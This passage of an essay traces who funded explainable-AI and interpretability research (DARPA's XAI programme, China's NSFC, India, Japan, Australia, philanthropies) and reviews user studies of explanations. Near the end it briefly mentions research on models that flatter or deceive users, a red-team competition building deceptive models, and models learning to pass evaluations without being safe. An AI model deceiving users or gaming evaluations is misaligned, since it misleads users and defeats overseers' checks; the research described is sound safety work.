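15 × 0.4 + 6 × 3 + 3 × (8 to 12) = RMB 48 million to 60 million

At the exchange rate in CSET's translation, that is about $6.7 million to $8.3 million, spread over three or four years. But NSFC starts a new set of projects every year. If every set were as large as the one for 2025, yearly spending would eventually level off at about the total for one set, or roughly half of DARPA's average yearly spending on the XAI programme between 2017 and 2019. The real figure may be lower, because NSFC funded no big combined projects under the plan in 2024. These amounts cover only direct costs, and much of the money goes to chemistry, cell biology and materials.

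The difference is larger for a single laboratory. One of the RMB 3 million grants is worth about $104,000 a year, near the low end of the French ASTRID grants and far less than each DARPA team could expect.

### Is the civilian plan also military?

NSFC says the plan is meant to serve national strategic needs, including China's "dominant position" in international competition in science and technology. That purpose is broad enough to include defence, but NSFC lists no military application for 2025.

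Universities may link China's civilian funding for explainable AI to its military. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA), which has long-standing ties to China's defence industry, invited its departments to apply for this funding in *关于组织国家自然科学基金委…项目申报的通知* (2024). The same notice advertised a separate plan on high-speed flight for space transport. Whether NUAA won any of the explainable AI funding, and whether the results went into a weapon, can only be inferred. A researcher there might just as easily have used a grant to study chemical reactions.

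There is a documented general route from civilian technology to the armed forces. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, reports that traditional defence companies lead this market but that the PLA also buys from other firms. An explanation method developed with NSFC money could follow that route, especially if it was published, and so could one developed at Stanford. Showing that the Chinese military had shaped the method would require evidence from before the research began, such as a PLA officer's presence on the committee that chose the topics.

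### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India has a framework specifically for military AI, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it on 17 October 2024. According to DRDO (2024), the framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It includes criteria for judging a system against each principle, and companion guidelines list measures to take while building a system.

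DRDO addressed the ETAI framework to developers and evaluators, so they are the people who most need to understand a system under it. Transparency for them could mean full documentation of the training data, which would help the test engineer in the truck example but not the analyst. At the launch, Chauhan stressed that systems must work as intended and resist attack by adversaries. Kamat did mention transparency, alongside reliability, robustness and safety. The framework came from DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group, a laboratory best known for cryptography, which may help explain the attention to attacks.

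It is less clear who must follow the framework. DRDO promised to play a key role in implementing it and to give all necessary support. But Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an article from an Indian air-power think tank, argues that the country's defence AI governance "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". It relies on each organisation's internal practices, and there are no legal penalties for ignoring them. In Britain, JSP 936 applies to suppliers through their contracts. An Indian start-up that delivered an opaque classifier might lose the next order, but only if the buyer considered explainability important.

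Gowri also proposes that the armed forces should give AI more responsibility in stages. People first take part in every decision, then supervise, and finally step back almost entirely once there is "sufficient confidence" in the system's performance and safety. This confidence comes from accuracy and experience, so a classifier that had been right for two years could reach the last stage without anyone knowing why it was right.

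Indian officials have kept citing the framework. In February 2026 DRDO's Chandrika Kaushik referred to it while arguing that India can't depend on foreign models for critical defence uses, according to *DRDO Chief Urges Indigenous AI for Defence, Warns Against Foreign Dependence* (2026). In October an Indian delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee about it, IANS reported in *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

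The wish for Indian models could matter more to mechanistic research than the principle of transparency does. Gowri writes that India currently uses open-source language models on Western cloud services. Open models give Indian engineers the weights but usually not the full training data. Without that data, they would struggle to tell whether a suspicious group of activations came from tampering or from an accident of the data. A model trained in India would give them both the weights and the data.

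### Japan and Australia

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of equipment. Staff first sort each project by risk. A missile that uses AI to identify its target, for example, counts as high risk. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review and then a technical review. In the technical review, the ministry considers, among other things, whether operators will properly understand the system and whether people can verify how it works.

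Japan's reviewers are in a good position to influence methods, if they choose to, because they see systems during development, when engineers can still choose an interpretable model or train the network to produce explanations along with its labels. By the time an army is buying a finished classifier, a post-hoc explanation may be the only option left. The guidelines don't fund research, so the equipment project would have to pay for a better explanation from its own budget, which also has to cover range and accuracy.

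Australia began earlier and less formally, with *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, dated 2020, which grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra that the country's defence science group helped to run. The paper covers responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Trust mostly concerns the people who work with a system, and traceability is for whoever has to reconstruct what it did. The paper offers project teams a checklist and a table for rating ethical risks, and for larger programmes it adds a plan that the contractor would write. It was presented as a contribution to discussion, not as official policy, so suppliers did not have to comply.

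Some of the authors came from Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that Australia's defence department helped fund. The centre worked on autonomous vehicles and the ethics and law of using them, and treated explanation as one possible source of trust. Counting its whole budget as money for explainable AI would greatly exaggerate Australian demand.

In a three-page submission to the UN, Australia (2025) described an approach based on testing and evaluation, training for each capability, and legal review of new weapons. It acknowledged that AI creates new difficulties for testing and certification, but set no requirement for explanation. A short diplomatic document is unlikely to contain much technical detail, and Australia may well ask for more in its contracts. A demand for explanation would most likely come from the legal reviews, which Australia has promoted abroad through expert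 workshops every year since 2023. A reviewer who shares Boothby's worry about systems that pass tests for the wrong reasons could refuse to approve a weapon on test scores alone.

### The four countries compared

| Text | Whose understanding | At what stage | With what money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military journals, 2020–2022 | Commanders and operators, as a concern and not a rule | Mostly use in combat | None |
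| Chinese NSFC plan, since 2022 | Researchers | Basic research | Civilian, RMB 48–60 million for the 2025 projects |
| Indian ETAI framework, 2024 | Developers and evaluators | Development and evaluation | Support from DRDO, amount not given |
| Japanese guidelines, 2025 | Operators and reviewers | Research and development | Equipment projects' own budgets |
| Australian method, 2020 | Operators and investigators | Design and purchase | Defence science group and a defence-backed research centre |

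All five came after DARPA's call of August 2016, so some of the demand may have spread from the United States. The Chinese authors followed American work closely, and one of Bresnick's categories for their articles is accounts of how other militaries, mostly the American one, develop AI systems. If they took the black-box problem from DARPA, their agreement with DARPA is weaker evidence of an independent military need.

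But they could also have run into the problem themselves, as does anyone who trains a neural network and has to defend its answers to a superior. Civilian ideas are another possible source. India's list includes fairness and privacy, which are central to debates about loans and hiring but seldom the first concern when choosing weapons. DRDO's Suma Varughese said at the launch that the framework would apply equally well to other sectors, and India may have started from civilian principles and adapted them for the armed forces.

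## Who paid for the main interpretability methods

Research calls and policies record what governments wanted from researchers. The papers that followed usually name their funders in a short note before the references, so readers can check who funded which method. This section covers twelve well-known methods published between 2013 and 2023, including both explanations an analyst might see and tools that alignment researchers use.

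The oldest is deconvolutional visualisation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it to trace a unit's activation back to the patterns in an image that had caused it. Five others are feature-attribution methods:

- LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model around one input.
- Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), draws a heat map from the activations in a late layer of an image network.
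- Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up how sensitive the output is at each step between a blank input and the real one.
- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides credit for the output among the inputs with a rule from game theory.
- RISE, from *RISE* (2018), hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

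The remaining six deal with a network's internals. TCAV, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tests whether a concept the user defines with example pictures, such as stripes, affects the network's answer. *Network Dissection* (2017) matches single units to concepts, and *GAN Dissection* (2018) switches such units on and off. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced circuits, small groups of connected units studied through the weights between them. ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), edits a single fact in a language model. Sparse autoencoders, which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), separate a model's activations into features that people can understand more easily.

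The last column of the table gives the number of months between DARPA's August 2016 call and each paper's first appearance online. NSF is the US National Science Foundation, and Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving.

| Method | First posted | Authors' institutions | Stated funders | Months from the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolutional visualisation | Nov 2013 | New York University | NSF, Microsoft Research, a Sloan Fellowship | 33 before |
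| LIME | Feb 2016 | University of Washington | Office of Naval Research, a centre partly sponsored by DARPA | 6 before |
| Grad-CAM | Oct 2016 | Virginia Tech | Office of Naval Research, Army Research Office, NSF, foundations, companies | 2 after |
| Integrated gradients | Mar 2017 | Google | None named | 7 after |
| Network dissection | Apr 2017 | MIT | NSF, a Defense Department fellowship, companies | 8 after |
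| SHAP | May 2017 | University of Washington | NSF, National Institutes of Health, American Cancer Society | 9 after |
| TCAV | Nov 2017 | Google | None named | 15 after |
| RISE | Jun 2018 | Boston University | DARPA XAI programme | 22 after |
| GAN dissection | Nov 2018 | MIT, IBM and others | DARPA XAI programme, NSF, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, Nvidia | 27 after |
| Circuits | Mar 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 43 after |
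| ROME | Feb 2022 | MIT, Northeastern University, Technion in Israel | Two DARPA programmes including XAI, Open Philanthropy, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation | 66 after |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | Sep 2023 | EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and others | Open Philanthropy and other philanthropic grants, OpenAI, CoreWeave | 85 after |

Six of the twelve papers acknowledge defence funding, and three of those name the XAI programme. The programme's teams first met on 9 May 2017, and six of the twelve methods, including four of the five attribution methods, were public by the end of that month, which limits how much the programme can have caused. DARPA's call for proposals came out earlier and could have encouraged researchers who never received its money, but neither the SHAP paper nor the integrated gradients paper cites the call.

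A table like this only includes methods that succeeded. DARPA may have paid for a dozen others that nobody uses.

### LIME before and after the call

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin posted LIME in February 2016, while DARPA was still preparing its call. They acknowledged two awards from the Office of Naval Research and support from the TerraSwarm centre, part of a semiconductor research programme with DARPA among its sponsors. Judging by their numbers, both awards date from fiscal year 2013, well before LIME. One number begins with W911NF, an Army prefix, so that award may have come from the Army instead. American defence money therefore helped pay for LIME, but probably as general support for machine learning research and not because anyone in the military had asked for explanations.

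Ribeiro and his colleagues also judged explanations much as DARPA later would. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label any photograph containing snow "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

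The experiment was small and its participants were unusually well prepared, so it is weak evidence about analysts. But it tested whether an explanation makes people stop relying on a bad model, which is half of appropriate reliance, and it came out six months before DARPA asked for such tests. DARPA had surveyed researchers before writing its call, so it is at least as likely to have taken this standard from the field as the field is to have taken it from DARPA.

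After August 2016, DARPA mainly gave LIME publicity by citing it in its call for proposals and offering money for similar methods. It is hard to say how much this increased LIME's use. People had good reasons to adopt LIME anyway, because it works with any classifier and needs no access to a model's internals.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee developed SHAP, LIME's best-known successor, with money from civilian science and health funders rather than defence. They worked at the same university as Ribeiro, thanked him for his feedback and treated LIME as one member of a larger family of methods. They also compared SHAP's explanations with those of ordinary people recruited online, so testing explanations against human judgement did not depend on DARPA's money either. They motivated the work by a "growing tension between the accuracy and interpretability of model predictions". This sounds very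 like DARPA's call, but anyone who had compared a decision tree with a deep network in those years could have made the same observation.

Of the attribution papers, only *RISE* names the XAI programme as a funder, and it fits the programme's published standard rather badly. It mainly claims to beat earlier methods on automatic tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the output. DARPA evidently didn't require every paper to report a user study, so researchers could accept its funding and still publish work on faithfulness.

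### From network dissection to language models

Network dissection is the strongest candidate for a defence contribution to mechanistic interpretability. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and three colleagues at MIT wanted to measure how many units in an image network correspond to something a person can name. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the network many images in which people have already outlined objects, parts, materials and textures.
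2. For each unit, mark the regions of each image where its activation is unusually high.
3. Compare those regions with the outlines of every concept.
4. Label the unit with the concept that fits best, provided the fit is good enough.

The measure of fit is the overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover together:

fit = overlap ÷ (unit's region + concept's region − overlap)

If a unit responds to 100 pixels and the wheels in the picture cover 200, with 60 pixels in both, then 240 pixels belong to at least one of the two. The fit is 60 ÷ 240, or 0.25. The method's labels sometimes differ from the ones a person would choose. For example, people described one unit as a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered".

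*Network Dissection* also reports a result relevant to DARPA's belief that explainability and accuracy are in tension. Adding batch normalisation, a standard technique for speeding up training, made the units much less interpretable but barely changed accuracy (50.5 per cent against 50.0). The MIT team concluded that interpretability is "neither a prerequisite nor an obstacle to discriminative power". They posted the paper a month before the XAI teams first met.

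Defence money already supported some of the first version of the work. Aude Oliva, one of the five, held a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which is sponsored by the Defense Department's basic research office and was funded by the Office of Naval Research. The team also had an NSF grant titled "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", which, judging by its number, dates from 2015. So they had funding to look inside image networks before DARPA published its call.

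In November 2017 the group posted a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Its list of funders is almost the same but adds a contract from the XAI programme. The two versions are about the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the public record, and they differ little. The method is the same, and so are most of the questions about architectures and training. In the conclusion, the group added a sentence expressing hope for "more interpretable and explainable AI systems". The word "explainable" may have come from DARPA, though it was already fairly common by late 2017.

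The larger change came a year later with *GAN Dissection*, which also names the XAI programme. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to spot fakes. Bau and his colleagues again found units that matched objects, but this time they also switched those units on and off. In a network that draws conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or the windows. Tables and chairs shrank but did not disappear. Switching on the units for doors added doors to buildings but not to the sky.

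The researchers also used the method to repair flawed images. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that caused visible flaws. When the researchers switched those units off, people judged the new image more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. These interventions provide causal evidence, which Raytheon BBN's team lacked when it explained a bicycle by pointing to an active wheel unit.

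ROME applied the same style of research to language models. Kevin Meng, Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov first located a fact with a procedure they named causal tracing. They ran the model on a sentence about, for example, the Space Needle and saved its activations. Then they scrambled the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer output "Seattle". They put the saved activations back one at a time and recorded which ones restored the answer. Those activations were mostly in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.

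To check this, they changed the weights at that point. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several differently worded sentences, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. Other editing methods tended either to fail when the wording changed or to change the description of Millikan too. ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction.

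*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* is the only paper of the twelve that names both DARPA and an alignment funder. DARPA funded Meng and Bau through the XAI contract also listed in the longer network dissection paper, and through SAIL-ON, a programme on AI that can cope with unexpected changes. Open Philanthropy supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov with a grant for AI alignment. The team also thanked three people whose discussions, "financial support, and encouragement enabled this project". One was Bill Ferguson, who worked on the XAI programme at Raytheon BBN.

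DARPA funded work by Bau for more than four years, during which he moved from matching units in image networks with concepts to causal studies of language models. In their 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers counted network dissection and GAN dissection among its techniques. Without the funding, this line of work might well have been slower or smaller.

But DARPA's requirements probably did not produce the shift to causal methods. The 2016 call did not demand causal evidence, and nobody in the ROME paper used an explanation to decide whether to rely on a system. Its 15 volunteers compared edited text for fluency and consistency. Other researchers were already using causal methods on language models, and the ROME team credits work from 2020 that traced gender bias to individual neurons. Most plausibly, DARPA paid good researchers who were already interested in the internals of networks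 and let them follow that interest.

### Why an acknowledgement is weak evidence

Many acknowledgements list funding for a researcher rather than for the project. The network dissection papers list a Vannevar Bush fellowship for Oliva and a Facebook fellowship for Zhou, but Zhou's fellowship is not good evidence that Facebook wanted units matched to concepts. Researchers also have an incentive to list every grant connected to a project, because funders expect credit and count papers when they report results. "Partially supported" could mean that a grant paid for most of a student's salary or for a few trips to conferences.

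The notes also contain mistakes. Besides LIME's apparent Army award, *GAN Dissection* gives a contract number that is missing its last digit. Company papers often don't mention funding. The TCAV and integrated gradients papers thank colleagues but name no outside funder, presumably because Google paid the salaries. Tallying acknowledgements therefore overstates government influence and understates company influence.

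Funding can also influence research in ways that a paper's acknowledgements don't show. Four years of steady funding may keep a young researcher on a topic they would otherwise have left after one paper. The best evidence of this would be the grant applications, which contain the researchers' plans from before they were funded.

### Why counts of papers do not settle it

Papers on explainable AI multiplied after 2016, and DARPA's managers later called their programme a catalyst. However, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call for proposals, and the regulation took effect in 2018, while the programme was running. Yearly paper counts therefore cannot show how much of the growth was due to each.

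The papers' references and examples give limited evidence of motive. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* cites a 2016 article on the European "right to explanation" but not DARPA's call. It tests TCAV on a model that grades diabetic damage to the retina, and the integrated gradients team used a similar model. Medicine is a more obvious motive than defence for these two Google methods.

Machine learning as a whole was also growing quickly, so a fair count would measure explainable AI's share of all machine learning papers. If, hypothetically, papers on explainable AI increased tenfold while all machine learning papers increased fivefold, that share would only double. The count would also have to account for changing labels. DARPA promoted the word "explainable", so some of the growth may come from researchers renaming work they were already doing.

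### Company laboratories and philanthropic grants

The movement called mechanistic interpretability developed mostly without government funding. According to *Zoom In*, Chris Olah began trying in 2018 to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work, and *Zoom In* thanks OpenAI for "institutional support". Olah had earlier worked at Google Brain and later co-founded Anthropic, so the research moved between companies with him.

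The companies also shared tools and ideas. The TCAV team thanked Olah and Ludwig Schubert, another of the circuits researchers, for the use of their code. Olah and his colleagues wrote that all their work on the image network they studied was indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, whose early pictures of what such networks respond to appeared on Google's research blog in 2015. They also thanked many neuroscientists. *Network Dissection* is one of 44 works they cite, so research with some defence money was a small part of what they drew on.

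Sparse autoencoders have a more scattered history. The basic technique was already in Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes. It appeals to interpretability researchers because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers hope that each feature means one thing.

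Cunningham's team did this work with several small contributions, none from a defence funder. Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Logan Riggs had one from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on long-term risks. Cunningham had help from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided computing power to EleutherAI.

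Anthropic published its own work on the technique in the same year, and OpenAI followed. Recent work still has a mix of funders. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) came out of research at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and an NSF graduate fellowship supported one of the researchers.

### Why two research communities formed

Academic researchers had been studying the insides of language models for years before the circuits group did. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this community to 2016, when natural language processing researchers began publishing analyses of how networks represent grammar. The community had its own workshop by 2018 and its own track at the field's main conference by 2020. Its members used methods that mechanistic researchers now use too. They looked for meaning in individual neurons, trained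 small classifiers on a model's activations, and sometimes intervened on the model to test their findings.

The separation began in computer vision. In 2020 most people still thought of machine learning as image classification, and of interpretability as saliency maps. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, which was new within vision, from saliency methods, which were attracting growing criticism. In 2021, after language models had become much more powerful, the circuits researchers moved to studying them, largely without engaging the interpretability researchers already working on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe call this move a "historical accident" that confused the field's terminology, and complain that the newcomers often reinvented older methods and repeated old debates.

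The newcomers also had different motives, having come from a movement of AI safety researchers who thought interpretability was important for philosophical reasons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety, but that seems too simple, since the language researchers started out studying grammar. The paper also reports that language researchers accused the newcomers of ignoring established work, and that the newcomers replied that detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight.

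Defence funding has no obvious role here. Most of the saliency methods that Olah wanted to distance himself from date from 2013 to 2017, too early for the XAI programme to have produced them, though it later produced another, *RISE*.

Funding did later affect how researchers used the label "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's "financial and social context" now encourages the older community to describe its work this way. As a result, the word has at least four meanings, ranging from research on causal mechanisms inside a model to any interpretability research. A funder that counts "mechanistic" papers today will therefore include some by researchers who use the word because it attracts support.

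### Who pays now

AI companies are in the strongest position because they employ interpretability teams and own the weights of the most capable models. They rarely publish what they spend, so nobody can compare it with the roughly $73 million that DARPA planned for the XAI programme. Government money comes from several sources with different aims, including DARPA's AI Forge and the white-box research at Britain's AI Security Institute.

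Philanthropic funding matters most to researchers outside AI companies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported work on both ROME and sparse autoencoders. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme supports researchers at universities and non-profits, with a focus on deceptive behaviour, such as models flattering users or knowingly giving them harmful advice. Schmidt Sciences does not state the programme's total budget.

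Schmidt Sciences is also setting a standard of success, as DARPA did in 2016. It is running a competition in which red teams prepare models that deceive and blue teams try to detect the deception without knowing in advance what to look for. The test resembles IARPA's search for hidden triggers more than the XAI programme's user studies, because methods are judged on whether they detect the deception, not on whether users find their explanations clear, persuasive or helpful.

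In its 2026 funding call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences asks when interventions on a model's features or circuits work better than training it to behave differently, and whether researchers can tell from a model's internals that it has learned to pass evaluations instead of being safe. Applicants need not match these questions exactly, but laboratories that depend on such grants have as much reason to favour them as earlier laboratories had to add an interface and a user study for DARPA.

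## Experiments on whether explanations help the people who use them

DARPA judged explanations mainly by whether they helped users make better decisions. Researchers have run many experiments to test this, some of them funded by the XAI programme. The results depend heavily on how researchers define improvement, because people can come to trust a system more while using it less well.

### A hundred marks and two analysts

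Suppose the vehicle classifier marks 100 vehicles as missile launchers and is right about 80 of them. Two analysts each review all 100 marks. An analyst makes a good decision by accepting a correct mark or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Correct marks accepted (of 80) | Wrong marks accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 76 | 16 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Analyst B | 70 | 5 | 70 + 15 = 85 |

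Analyst A accepts 92 marks and Analyst B accepts 75, so A evidently trusts the classifier more. But A makes 80 good decisions, no more than someone who accepted every mark without looking, while B makes 85. If an explanation persuaded B to behave like A, B would make worse decisions but would probably report more trust on a questionnaire.

This count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A accepts 16 harmless vehicles as launchers and dismisses four real launchers, while B accepts five and dismisses ten. If dismissing a launcher is k times as bad as accepting a harmless vehicle, the total costs are:

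A: 16 + 4k  
B: 5 + 10k

A and B are equally good when k is about 1.8. A unit under missile attack may well set k higher and prefer A, while a commander choosing targets in a town would presumably set it lower and prefer B. Reporting only accuracy in effect sets k at 1.

Accuracy can also rise without the analyst learning anything. An analyst who decided on each mark by tossing a coin would make about 50 good decisions. If an explanation led this analyst to accept every mark, the number would rise to 80, but the analyst would be no better at noticing a wrong mark.

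Researchers can avoid being misled by this if they record what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of how to explain warnings about cyberattacks on drones, logs operators' decisions before and after they use the explanations. It then uses two measures:

- Of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the operator switch?
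- Of the cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the operator hold firm?

A good explanation should raise at least one of these figures without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will raise the first and lower the second.

### Satisfaction, understanding and trust

The XAI programme's psychology team did much of the early work on measurement. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to measure six things: how good an explanation is, how satisfied users are with it, how well they understand the system, how curiosity drives them to look for explanations, whether their trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the person and the system perform together. William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists three of the paper's four authors, Robert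 Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, as members of the team.

These measures can give conflicting results. An analyst might find a saliency map clear and satisfying without realising that the classifier fails on long loads. A test of the analyst's mental model, such as having them predict what the classifier will do with a truck full of logs, would reveal the gap. Curiosity also matters in practice, although it was not among the headings Gunning gave bidders, because an analyst who never wonders why the map highlights the road won't investigate further.

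*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) separates trust, which researchers usually measure by asking people to reflect, from reliance, which they can observe. The same team's *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified, and cites research from the 1990s in which people lost trust in a system over errors that did not affect its overall performance. So DARPA's own advisers knew about the analysts' problem, but not every team the agency funded tested for it.

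### What the DARPA teams found

Roughly 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, but researchers guided only about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The teams used such different tasks and measures that an average of their results would mean little.

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes several Oregon State University studies of AI agents that play strategy games. In the first, 124 participants watched an agent decide which quarter of a map to attack. They predicted each of its 14 decisions before seeing what it did. One group received no explanations, another saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing the reward it predicted for each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote down how they thought the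 agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's moves more than the saliency maps did. But in every group, success varied widely from one decision to the next, and people showed no sign of improving with practice. An operator who can describe a system well but can't predict what it will do next will still have trouble deciding when to rely on it.

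The researchers suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because it had no coherent model of the game for people to learn. They built another that played a version of StarCraft II by predicting the results of possible moves. Its tree of predictions completely recorded how it reached each decision, but was too large to show in full. Eleven students who could explore parts of the tree made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning. Another eleven, who studied an agent that did not look ahead, made 20 such comments. The result was encouraging, but the study was small, and the researchers counted comments without establishing whether they were correct.

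The team then borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s and soldiers use to discuss a training exercise once it is over. In the AI version, a facilitator first explains the game and the agent's goal. For each decision, participants say what they think should happen, see what happens, explain why, and note what they have learned. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together.

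*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge et al., 2022) tested the procedure on people who knew strategy games but not AI. All participants had the same explanations and were asked to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only half followed the procedure. Those who did made an average of 13.2 reports each, compared with 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports described real flaws. They were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

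That is a large effect, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed, because both groups had them. The participants could also replay the game and think it over, as a test engineer or test pilot might, but a busy analyst could not do this for every mark.

The review is also one of the clearer cases of military influence on this research. The procedure and much of the money came from the US military, and the result was a new way to assess an AI agent. The review influenced how people used the explanations more than how the software generated them.

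Another DARPA-funded team, at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on a self-driving model that takes advice. *Advisable Learning for Self Driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation to Action Rules* (2020) describes how the model writes a sentence about what it observes, such as a red light, and derives an action from that sentence. In a simulator, the model failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often when the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

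Twenty judges then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Their trust rose slightly when they saw its explanations and significantly when they saw it accept advice. The programme's managers found this intriguing and suggested that future systems should also take explanations from people. But the judges' trust may have been misplaced. A passenger who points out a red light improves the car's driving, but the car's need for that help shows that it can miss a red light. A better test would have asked the judges when they would take the wheel, then checked whether the car failed at those moments.

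### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known independent experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, after noticing that studies reporting benefits from explanations usually involved an AI that was much better than the people it advised. In one such study, people working alone could identify fake hotel reviews only 51 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the AI's help they reached 75 per cent, but the AI alone reached 87 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

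Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw explanations. About 100 people in each condition passed the screening. For the reviews, the explanations were the words LIME identified as most influential. Marco Ribeiro, who had helped invent LIME, was one of the researchers.

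On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence also brought no significant benefit.

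Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. People therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out on average. Book reviews were a partial exception, since highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews anyway, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

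This gives an armed force reason to ask whether a confidence score would be enough before it pays for an explanation. However, the score has to reflect how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the poor confidence scores that their language model first gave for the reviews. The Air Force's overconfident target recogniser would have badly misled an analyst.

The experiment also shows why researchers have to test the model, as well as users' decisions, to learn whether an explanation is faithful. In one condition, a researcher chose which phrases to highlight without reference to what the model had computed. People made about equally good decisions with these phrases and with LIME's. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the researcher's phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence.

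### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that used different scores, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction, it is:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ typical spread of scores

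If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

For many military uses, the first comparison is more relevant. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it suits cases where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A commander who must approve a strike, for example, can't be replaced by the classifier simply because it scores higher. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to emphasize them less.

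Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. People classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

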